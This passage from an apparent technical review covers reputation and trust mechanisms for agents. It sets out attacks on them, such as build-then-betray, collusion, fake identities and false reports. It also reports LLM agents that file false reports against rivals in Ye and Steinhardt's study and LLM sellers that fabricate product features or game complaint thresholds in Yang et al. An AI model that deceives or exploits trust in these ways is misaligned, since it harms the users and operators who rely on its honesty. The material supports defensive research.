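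| Wrongful rejection | Share of honest opponents whose score ever falls below the threshold | Include honest opponents that make mistakes |

The last step distinguishes a trust score that updates slowly from one that is miscalibrated, because only the slow score's error shrinks as the opponent continues its new behavior. Raising the update rate usually reduces the slow score's error too.

### Two agents with the same average

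Suppose agents A and B both use a moving average with an update rate of 0.1, a starting score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5. They differ only in that A records a defection as 0, while B gives the opponent the benefit of the doubt and records it as 0.5.

Each agent plays 30 rounds against each of 20 opponents, with Axelrod's payoffs. Twelve opponents play Tit-for-Tat, four play Tit-for-Tat but defect by accident in round 1, and four are traitors that play Tit-for-Tat for 12 rounds and then always defect.

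| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, all 20 opponents | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Average payoff, traitors | 48 | 36 |
| Loss against an informed agent, traitors | 8 | 20 |
| Detection delay, traitors | 6 rounds | not detected in 18 rounds |
| Calibration error, traitors after the change | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Average payoff, honest opponents that slipped | 75 | 87 |
| Calibration error, honest opponents that slipped | −0.01 | −0.14 |
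| Honest opponents wrongly rejected | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Agents A and B have equal averages but opposite faults. Agent B never stops trusting a traitor, because its score can approach 0.5 but never fall below it. Agent A stops after six betrayals, but a single accident also starts the cycle of retaliation described earlier.

For honest opponents that made a mistake, a tester needs to measure the rate of wrongful rejection as well as calibration error, which would be misleading on its own. A's scores for these opponents are almost perfectly calibrated because its retaliation makes them defect in half of all rounds, about as often as its scores predict. B underrates them but earns 12 more points per match than A.

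The tester varies the length of the betrayal and the update rate to find out which agent is slow and which is miscalibrated. The table shows the calibration error for traitors after they start defecting.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 rounds of betrayal, update rate 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 180 rounds of betrayal, update rate 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 18 rounds of betrayal, update rate 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
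| 180 rounds of betrayal, update rate 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

A's error nearly disappears, so A was slow to update. Faster updating would shorten its detection delay from six rounds to two. B misinterprets defections, so its error stays above 0.5 and it never detects a traitor, however long the match or high the update rate.

### Small subsets and held-out attacks

For a paired comparison of two agents, the tester subtracts one agent's payoff from the other's for each opponent and analyzes the differences.

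Babashov and Gini's gap of 17.2 points on probing opponents could come from similar differences across opponents or from one very large difference. If the differences over five opponents are 15, 16, 17, 18 and 20 points, their mean is 17.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 to 19.6. If they are 86, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is also 17.2, but the interval runs from about −31 to 65. With so few opponents, a tester should report every difference, especially since the usual interval assumes roughly normal data and the second set is far from normal.

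A perfect record against a small subset is also weak evidence. If an agent resists all 11 opponents drawn at random from a population, it could still fail against up to 24% of that population, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 randomly drawn opponents without a failure. Neither figure applies to opponents that the tester picked by hand, because they aren't a random sample. Repeating each match with new random seeds measures the results against the same 11 opponents more precisely, but it doesn't lower the limit because it adds no new opponents.

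If designers tune an agent until it withstands certain attacks, its success against them is weak evidence that it will withstand others. Testers should therefore keep whole families of attacks out of tuning, because a traitor that betrays after 20 rounds is hardly a new test for an agent tuned on traitors that betray after 15.

### A current case: MiniRep

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows much of this advice. Its system combines answers from ten language-model agents, up to three of which may be malicious. It keeps a record of each agent's past work, much as a trust score does, but uses it to weight the agent's vote rather than to decide whether to cooperate. A record alone would be easy to exploit, because three malicious agents that had built up more than half of the total weight could outvote seven honest ones.

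MiniRep therefore examines the current answers before it counts the votes:

1. It rates each answer's quality by how well it agrees with the others and by the opinion of a small language model trained to recognize correct answers. Agents built on the same model count as one source of agreement.
2. A small neural network looks for signs of manipulation, such as an answer that tries to override instructions.
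3. MiniRep raises or lowers each agent's historical weight according to these ratings. If it flags an answer of median quality as malicious, the agent keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight on that task, however good its record.
4. It limits the combined weight of agents built on the same model, selects seven of the ten agents and takes a weighted vote.
5. Afterwards, it updates the records. Its measure of recent quality falls faster than it rises, and a flagged agent has reduced influence for at least three tasks.

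Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks:

- Random coordinated: the attackers all give the same randomly chosen wrong answer.
- Optimized coordinated: they search for the wrong answer likely to do the most damage.
- Diverse collusion: they support one wrong conclusion with different arguments.
- On-off: they work honestly for 30 tasks and then attack in every task.
- Adaptive: they also start with 30 honest tasks, but then only some of them attack at a time.
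- Arithmetic operator: an attacker changes one operation in an otherwise honest answer.
- Boundary value: an attacker changes one limit or constant.

Four mixes of strong and weak models, four ways of choosing the malicious agents and the seven attacks give 112 conditions per dataset. The datasets were MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval Pro (programming) and GoEmotions (labeling the emotions in short texts), with 100 tasks from each. The tests compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including plain majority voting and the Beta rule. All methods received the same stored answers, so random variation in the agents' answers could not affect the comparison.

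On MATH, MiniRep averaged 61.95% accuracy under attack, compared with 54.37% for the Beta rule, the next-best method. The scores without attacks suggest that this lead is not evidence of resistance to attack.

| Task and measure | MiniRep, no attack | Beta, no attack | MiniRep, attacked | Beta, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 66.75% | 55.25% | 61.95% | 54.37% |
| GoEmotions, all labels correct | 21.75% | 21.50% | 21.16% | 19.59% |
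| GoEmotions, partial credit (F1) | 34.42% | 35.89% | 33.94% | 34.87% |
| HumanEval Pro, programs passing | 77.75% | 76.75% | 78.15% | 73.87% |

Attacks lowered MiniRep's score on MATH by 4.80 points and the Beta rule's by only 0.88. MiniRep still came first because it was 11.5 points ahead without attacks. Its advantage on MATH therefore comes from choosing better answers in general. On the other three measures, attacks lowered MiniRep's scores less than Beta's, although MiniRep's F1 score on GoEmotions was lower than Beta's both with and without attacks.

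The MATH average also combines very different groups of agents. MiniRep beat the next-best method by 7 to 13 points in three of the four mixes. In the mix with only weak models, it scored 35.71%, slightly below Beta's 36.04%. MiniRep had the highest score outright in 84 of the 112 MATH conditions, another method did in 13, and the other 15 were ties for the top score.

Zhang and colleagues report separate results for the two build-then-betray attacks (on-off and adaptive) only on HumanEval Pro, with one mix of models. These results cover eight conditions. MiniRep beat the best other method in five, tied in two and lost in one, where it scored 79% against 82%. Its winning margins were 1 to 3 points, or one to three programs out of 100.

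Zhang and colleagues held out the arithmetic and boundary attacks when training the components that check answers. MiniRep still led on MATH under both attacks, by 7.3 and 8.1 points. But it flagged only about 35% of the malicious answers in these attacks on MATH and about 10% on HumanEval Pro, so its scores can't come mainly from catching attackers. The test also doesn't show how much the agents' records contributed, because MiniRep received the small model's assessment of each answer before the vote, while the other methods received it only afterwards. Giving the Beta rule the same assessment before the vote would make the comparison fairer.

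Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions aren't independent, because all of them reuse the same 100 tasks, and don't claim statistical significance. They also acknowledge that they assume agents keep the same identity, which rules out the re-entry attack that beat all five of Kerr and Cohen's systems, and that they didn't test attackers that know how the checking components work.

### Objections to adversarial tests

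Worst cases may be unrealistic. A search can produce an opponent that knows the agent's score to three decimal places and aims only to harm it, and protecting the agent against such an opponent may waste effort or make it reject honest opponents. Kerr and Cohen's results partly answer this objection, since their attackers knew nothing about the system and followed simple routines. But a market in which a third of sellers run the same attack is also an extreme case.

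It helps to report what an attack requires and how much the attacker gains. Agate and colleagues measure how long an attack takes to succeed and what share of agents must collude. Prober does worse against the slower agent than against the faster one, so an opponent trying to score points would have little reason to imitate Prober. An operator can reasonably worry less about attacks that are hard to carry out or gain the attacker little, provided the opponents aren't acting out of malice.

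Another objection is that designers will tune their agents to whatever subset testers publish. Zhang's thesis and MiniRep both illustrate this serious problem. Zhang combined existing trust models to make them more robust and found that most combinations withstood all six attacks, but these were the same six that had exposed the original weaknesses. MiniRep flags at most three in ten answers as suspicious, which is exactly the share of malicious agents in its tests. In real use, that share would be unknown. Held-out attacks reduce the problem, but the designers usually write those too. A stronger test would have another team write new attacks after the designers had stopped making changes.

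Labels such as "deceptive" can also be disputed, as with Joss and Soft Grudger. A written rule ensures that two testers form the same subset, but the rule may still be a poor one. Testers can address this by publishing results for each opponent and checking whether the conclusion holds without the disputed ones. In Kerr and Cohen's proliferation attack, for example, sellers flooded the market with duplicate offers but delivered everything they sold, so they weren't deceptive as defined here. Leaving that attack out doesn't change the main result, because re-entry alone made cheating more profitable than honesty in all five systems.

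## Update rules and safeguards that limit exploitation

The simplest remedy for a trust score that responds too slowly to betrayal is to make it fall faster than it rises. Other remedies detect sudden changes in conduct, limit what an opponent can gain from one betrayal, or bound the agent's total losses without relying on accurate trust scores. Nearly all of these remedies disadvantage honest opponents in some way.

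### Trust that falls faster than it rises

The moving average used so far has one update rate for every outcome. An agent can instead use a small rate u after cooperation and a larger rate d after defection:

after cooperation, new score = old score + u × (1 − old score)

after defection, new score = (1 − d) × old score.

Suppose an opponent defects at random with probability q. From a score of T, the average upward pull is (1 − q)u(1 − T) and the average downward pull is qdT. They balance at

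T = (1 − q)u / ((1 − q)u + qd).

When trust rises and falls at equal rates, it balances at 1 − q, the opponent's cooperation rate, so it balances at a threshold of 0.5 if the opponent defects half the time. When trust rises at rate u = 0.05 and falls at rate d = 0.3, it balances at 0.5 if the opponent's defection rate q is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%.

An opponent that knows its score and keeps it at or above 0.5 can defect even less often. It must cooperate 11 times after each defection before it can safely defect again, so it defects in about 8% of rounds, compared with 33% under equal rates of 0.3. An opponent that starts with a score of 1 and defects every round still exploits the agent in only two rounds.

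This protection also lowers the scores of honest opponents that make mistakes. An opponent that defects by mistake 10% of the time has an average score of 0.6 instead of 0.9, and its score typically differs from that average by 0.16, so it often falls below the threshold. An opponent that errs 15% of the time has an average score of 0.49.

An agent with these unequal rates can lose many more points when the opponent retaliates. With a starting score of 0.7, it gets 74 points against Prober, as many as the agent with equal rates of 0.3. Against the Tit-for-Tat player that defects by accident in round 1, it gets only 31 points, while the agents with equal rates of 0.3 and 0.1 get 60 and 72. The accident sets off two rounds of retaliation, after which the score is too low to recover and both players defect for the rest of the match.

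A rule can resist exploitation because it is designed to score opponents below their actual cooperation rates. The proof that a moving average eventually matches an opponent's cooperation rate requires scores to rise and fall at equal rates. With the unequal rates used here, the score of an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time stays 0.3 too low on average, however long the match. AER, whose penalties also grow with each defection, has the same property.

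An agent could get much of this protection from a calibrated score by raising the threshold. With both rates at 0.05 and a threshold of 6/7, or about 0.86, an opponent's score again balances at the threshold when it defects in 14% of rounds. The agent stops trusting an opponent with a score of 1 after four defections, and a careful opponent can defect in about 12% of rounds and stay trusted. A stranger that starts at 0.5 must also cooperate 25 times before the agent trusts it. But the score is right on average, which matters if the agent also uses it to decide how large a deal to accept.

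### TrustGuard

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, proposed a score for file-sharing and similar networks that treats a sudden change as evidence in its own right. In each period it combines three quantities:

trust = α × current conduct + β × history + γ × (current conduct − history).

Current conduct is the average rating in the latest period, and history is a weighted average over a fixed number of earlier periods. The weight γ is larger when conduct has worsened than when it has improved.

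In one experiment, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for falls and 0.05 for rises. A seller with a perfect history that cheats throughout one period drops from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A seller that has always cheated but is honest throughout one period rises from 0 to only 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend making γ larger than β for falls, which would punish a switch to cheating more severely, but in this experiment γ was smaller.

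The TrustGuard paper measures an attacker's cost as the average amount by which its honesty exceeds its trust score. For a moving average that raises and lowers scores at the same rate, this cost is zero in the long run. A high cost means that the attacker's score is too low on average, so TrustGuard also protects members by underrating attackers. It aims to underrate only attackers and to keep honest members' scores near 1.

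When attackers switched between good and bad conduct every 10 periods, their costs with a 5-period history were 0.63 times those with a 10-period history. With a 15-period history, their costs were 3.02 times those with a 10-period history. The history's length may not explain the whole increase, because the 15-period test also gave history more weight relative to current conduct.

An attacker that knows the length of the system's history can time its cycles to match, so that each bad spell drops out of the record. If the history covers 10 periods, an attacker that has cheated for 100 can restore its reputation by behaving well for 10 more. TrustGuard stores older periods as averages over longer and longer stretches, so eight numbers cover about 256 periods. The attacker then has to wait longer, but its bad spells still drop out eventually.

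Srivatsa and colleagues also tried irregular and gradual changes in conduct. Of the four patterns, the only ones they considered, regular switching took the attacker the least effort. They argue that averaging makes the score tolerant of honest mistakes, but their experiments on changing conduct measured only the attacker's effort.

### Detecting a change

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test tests directly for a change in the opponent's behavior. The agent keeps a running total, adding 1 for each defection and subtracting a fixed slack every round. If the total becomes negative, the agent resets it to zero. When the total reaches an alarm level, the agent stops cooperating.

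With a slack of 0.25, each defection adds 0.75 and each cooperation removes 0.25. The table shows how the alarm level affects the delay in detecting a constant defector and the average time before an honest opponent with a 5% error rate triggers a false alarm.

| Alarm level | Detection delay | Average rounds before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 374 |
| 2.25 | 3 | about 5,100 |
| 3 | 4 | about 64,000 |

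Each extra round of delay makes false alarms more than ten times rarer. Since the total can't go below zero, a good record earns no credit. A traitor that has cooperated 1,000 times therefore gets no more time before detection than one that has cooperated 10 times, whereas under the Beta rule it would.

CUSUM, like a moving average, has a trade-off between short detection delays and few false alarms. At a delay of two rounds, its chance of a false alarm within 100 rounds is about 23%, nearly the same as the 22% for a moving average with a rate of 0.3. At a delay of four rounds, CUSUM does better, with a chance of about 0.15% compared with 1% for a moving average.

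The slack also determines how often an opponent can defect without triggering the alarm. An opponent that defects every fourth round never pushes the total above 0.75, so it can continue indefinitely. Raising the alarm level allows a few extra defections at the start, but the sustainable rate stays at 25%. Lowering the slack to 0.1 cuts that rate to 10%, but an honest opponent then needs nine cooperations instead of three to clear one mistake.

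### Limiting what is at stake

No update rule helps if an opponent behaves perfectly until one very large deal. An agent can protect itself by refusing deals that would make betrayal worthwhile. For an agent that responds after one round, the earlier calculation gives a limit of w/(1 − w) times the usual size, where w is the chance of another round. If the agent takes k rounds to stop cooperating and all later deals are of the usual size, the limit becomes

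(2wᵏ − w)/(1 − w)

times the usual size. At w = 0.9, it falls from 9 to about 4 if the agent takes four rounds and to 1.6 if it takes six. A slow trust score therefore requires a tighter limit on stakes.

The calculation requires the agent to know w, but a limit can also be based on past payments. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) describes an earlier system called Bazaar, which flags a purchase as risky if its price exceeds the maximum flow between buyer and seller. The maximum flow is the most money that could pass between them through a network of past transactions if each link could carry only as much as the two parties it connects had already traded.

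Anduin uses a related idea to rate sellers that a buyer hasn't tried. Suppose the buyer has paid a familiar seller $10, and another account has paid that seller $4 and a new seller $50. This chain of payments can give the new seller at most $4 of trust, the smallest of the three amounts. If the new seller owns the other account, the $50 never left its control, but it still had to spend $4 with the familiar seller to fake that trust.

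Ramji and colleagues tested three versions on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made through x402 over 157 days. The version that best predicted buyers' choices gave the top rank to the next new seller a buyer chose for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating this version cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a method that counts customers with similar purchases.

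The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays, so it does not cover a seller that earned its customers honestly and now plans to cheat them. Payments also show only that somebody bought a service, not that it was good. Honest sellers lose business under any stake limit, because a newcomer with no connections gets no rating and a reliable partner may have to split a large order.

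### Random checks after trust

In the matches above, the agent sees every move without effort. Checking a real opponent's conduct may take effort, as when a customer inspects goods or checks a bill. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) asks when an agent should stop checking every time.

In the main model, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, matches last 50 rounds on average, and checking the opponent's move uses up 0.25 points a round. The trusting strategy plays Tit-for-Tat until the opponent has cooperated three more times than it has defected. It then always cooperates but checks each round with probability 0.25, and returns to Tit-for-Tat if it catches a defection. An exploiting strategy cooperates until it has earned trust in this way, then always defects. These two strategies competed with Tit-for-Tat, constant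 cooperators and constant defectors in a population of 100 players who tended to imitate high scorers.

By a rough calculation, random checking against an honest opponent saves three quarters of the points otherwise lost to checking, or about 8.8 points over the 47 rounds after trust begins. Against the traitor, the agent suffers four betrayals on average instead of one and loses 3 more points. Random checking is therefore better unless traitors make up well over half of the opponents that earn trust. If the stakes were ten times higher, the extra loss would be 30 points, but the saving would still be 8.8.

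The simulation results are consistent with this. The trusting strategy was the most common one when checking deducted up to about 0.3 points. When the deduction was large, constant defectors took over. In matches averaging 20 rounds, the trusting strategy did well at moderate stakes, but the traitor strategy dominated when stakes were 1,000 times the standard level. The trusting strategy succeeded across a wider range of stakes in longer matches, because many rounds of cooperation made up for a few betrayals.

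An intermediate checking rate worked best, because frequent checks waste effort and rare ones let the traitor exploit trust for a long time. When checks took little effort but trusting players seldom made them, having trust-based strategies in the population even reduced cooperation.

Han and colleagues assume that a check always reveals the truth, so honest players are never falsely accused. They also assume that the traitor knows exactly when the other player will relax, which they describe as the worst case for trust. An agent could make that moment harder to guess by varying its trust threshold.

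### Bounding losses without accurate scores

All of these remedies depend on detecting or predicting bad conduct. Another approach limits total damage even if the agent never works out who is hostile.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an influence limiter for systems that combine people's ratings to predict what a user will like. The limiter records how much each rater's opinion changed a prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system checks whether that change made the prediction more or less accurate, and credits or debits the rater accordingly. On the next item, it restricts the rater's influence so that the possible damage can't exceed the rater's accumulated credit plus a small allowance, c/n.

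Each rater can do at most c/n net damage, so an attacker with n identities can do at most c in total. If c is 1 and n is 100, a new rater can add at most 0.01 to the total error. A rater that has already reduced the error by 0.30 can later add at most 0.31.

The limiter protects against camouflage better than discounting witnesses by their record, because a witness that tells the truth and then lies can do little more harm than the good it did earlier. This result holds for any share of honest witnesses, and a witness gains the most influence by rating honestly. But the limiter measures harm as prediction error, so a witness could still earn credit on small deals and use it to mislead the agent on a large one, unless the agent weights errors by the value of the deal.

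This protection makes the system ignore some good information from honest raters until they have earned credit. Resnick and Sami show that the total information lost per rater grows in proportion to log(n/c). They also prove that any system with the same protection must lose information at this rate in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser. Therefore, no useful system of this kind can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities.

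*Deliberative Curation* (2026) presents a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Each new identity starts with a small minimum weight, so an attacker's influence grows roughly in proportion to the number of identities it creates. New identities must wait before gaining more weight, but the paper describes this as a weak barrier to a patient attacker.

The influence limiter's bound also covers only immediate damage. A false rating may distort later predictions by changing how the system combines other people's ratings, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan to exploit this.

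Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, gives a guarantee about payoffs instead. In each round, chance pairs two users, who may interact or decline. Each learns only their own payoff, which lies between −ρ and ρ. The benchmark is what the honest users would have earned by always interacting with one another and never with anyone else. With N users and T rounds, the honest users' expected total falls short of it by at most a constant times

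ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3).

If users average k interactions each, the shortfall per user grows as k^(2/3), so the loss per interaction shrinks over time and halves with eight times as many interactions. For a given share of honest users, the bound on each one's loss doesn't depend on the community's size. It also holds for every possible group of honest users at once, even if different groups want different things.

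The protocol keeps a probability of interacting for every pair of users, starting at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. If an honest group were doing much worse than its benchmark, it would clearly help to raise the probability for every pair inside the group and lower it for pairs that link a member to an outsider. The algorithm isn't told who is in the group, but it is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best fixed adjustment of this kind. The honest group therefore can't remain far below the benchmark.

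The guarantee covers cases where nobody can prove cheating. In Christiano's main example, the giver loses 1 point by doing a favor, and the recipient gains slightly more than 1 point on average but sometimes gains nothing. A recipient who gains nothing can't tell whether the giver did the favor or only claimed to.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many interactions. Suppose half the users are honest and a favor is worth 3 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed payoff becomes positive after about 13,800 interactions per user. Christiano believes a better analysis or protocol could reduce the exponent in k^(2/3) to 1/2, which would lower this number to about 580. He proves that no protocol can reduce the exponent below 1/2, because honest users must lose some points to find out who is dishonest.

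The theorem also has demanding assumptions. Users need verifiable identities and a way to broadcast to everyone. Payoffs must be equal on average within each honest pair, or one side must have nothing at stake, or users must be able to pay each other compensation. The protocol handles one interaction at a time and requires a large central calculation.

Honest reporting is also an assumption, and a user can gain in the short term by reporting a lower payoff than the true one. Each additional dishonest user can add to the total loss, so the bound gives little protection where users can freely create new identities. Christiano suggests requiring newcomers to leave a refundable deposit large enough to cover the harm they could do, which is another form of stake limit.

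### Reputation among agents that report one another

Two recent experiments tested reputation rules on language-model agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents that could report rivals for breaking rules. The agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. An agent removed for a violation earned nothing more.

Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Some were trained on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks. Others were told to win at all costs, and some of these were also encouraged to abuse the reporting system. Each of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent ran eight times, for 15 rounds each time.

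When any report led to removal, the bad agents with unrelated harmful training made many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments. Good agents were removed there almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same models mostly reported real violations, perhaps because overfishing by others hurt them too.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms:

- Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
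- Checked asks a small language model to verify each report first.
- Backfire also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each reporter a reliability score by a Beta rule, starting at 2/3. Reports add this score to the target's suspicion total, and a check takes place once the total reaches 2/3.
- EscRepVote works in the same way, but each false report counts more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9.

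The escalation targets reporters that mix true and false reports. The table applies the two formulas to some possible records.

| Reporter's record | RepVote score | EscRepVote score |
|---|---|---|
| New reporter | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 valid, 1 false | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10 valid, 5 false | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 90 valid, 10 false | 0.89 | 0.36 |

Under RepVote, a reporter can make one false report for every two valid ones and still trigger a check by itself each time. EscRepVote stops this, but it also penalizes an honest reporter that is wrong 10% of the time (last row). A 15-round simulation is too short for this penalty to matter much.

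The next table gives the results. A value of 1 means a mechanism did no better than chance at removing violators while sparing others, and higher values are better.

| Mechanism | Lowest value | Highest value | Settings where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

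EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and beat RepVote in 10. Backfire came first more often, especially against agents that abused the system heavily, but it did worse than chance in one setting because it also removed honest agents for mistaken reports. An operator who doesn't know what kind of opponent to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote. The experiments didn't include attackers that try to fool the model that checks reports.

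### Penalties when nobody can verify the truth

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that can't check claims at all. Language models wrote the product listings and often invented features, even when instructed to be honest. The platform's only evidence was buyers' complaints, some of them mistaken. For the same rate of deception, buyers complained less as a seller's reputation rose.

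Their rule, CARP, ignores complaints up to a tolerated rate and penalizes the rest more heavily when the seller's reputation is high:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − tolerated rate).

The tolerated rate was 7.5% and λ was about 3.6, so the penalty for exceeding that rate by the same amount is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The platform can't directly observe how far complaints fall as reputation rises, so it sets λ from an assumption about this.

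The comparison used four models and 30 random markets of 30 sellers over five rounds. The table shows how much of their sales honest sellers kept.

| Rule | Honest sales kept |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| Beta rule, moving average or CUSUM | 96% |
| Fixed penalty per complaint | 91% |
| CARP without the tolerated rate | 89% |

CARP also gave the best overall result for all four models, counting both harm to buyers and honest sellers' lost sales. Removing the tolerated rate made CARP the harshest rule in the table, so its fairness comes from allowing for the usual level of mistaken complaints. Adding a similar allowance to the other rules might close much of the gap.

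The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. On its own, it barely changed how much the models fabricated. Fabrication fell only when a seller also received a short note after its score dropped, suggesting that it reconsider its recent behavior. When the note stayed in place, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. The note is part of the seller's own software, so an operator who wants to cheat could leave it out.

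A seller can fabricate just enough to stay within the tolerated rate. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller who did this perfectly would mislead 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if the rate of mistaken complaints quadrupled. Language models told to try this fabricated too much and lost their reputations. They misled 24–35% of buyers under CARP and 52–71% under CUSUM, which left them free to profit between alarms. The rule stops working if real complaints become too rare to distinguish from mistaken ones.

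### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Weakness addressed | Cost to honest opponents | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal update rates | Slow response to betrayal and quick recovery afterwards | Scores too low, with rejection likely at 15% errors | Defect about once in 12 rounds |
| TrustGuard | Switching between good and bad conduct | Slow recovery after a bad period | Cycles as long as the stored history |
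| CUSUM | Protection from a long good record | False alarms, more often with a shorter delay | Defect no more often than the slack allows |
| Stake limits | Honesty in small deals and betrayal in large ones | Lost large deals and barriers to newcomers | Many small betrayals |
| Random checks | The cost of checking every round | None if checks are accurate | Betray after earning trust when stakes are high and rounds few |
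| Influence limiter | False reports and camouflage | Some good information ignored | Unlimited identities or distortion of later predictions |
| Christiano's protocol | Unknown hostile users and noisy outcomes | Losses over thousands of interactions | Large numbers of new identities |
| EscRepVote | False reports mixed with true ones | Honest mistakes build up | Fooling the model that checks reports |
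| CARP | Noisy complaints and less scrutiny of trusted sellers | None measured | Fabricate within the tolerated rate |
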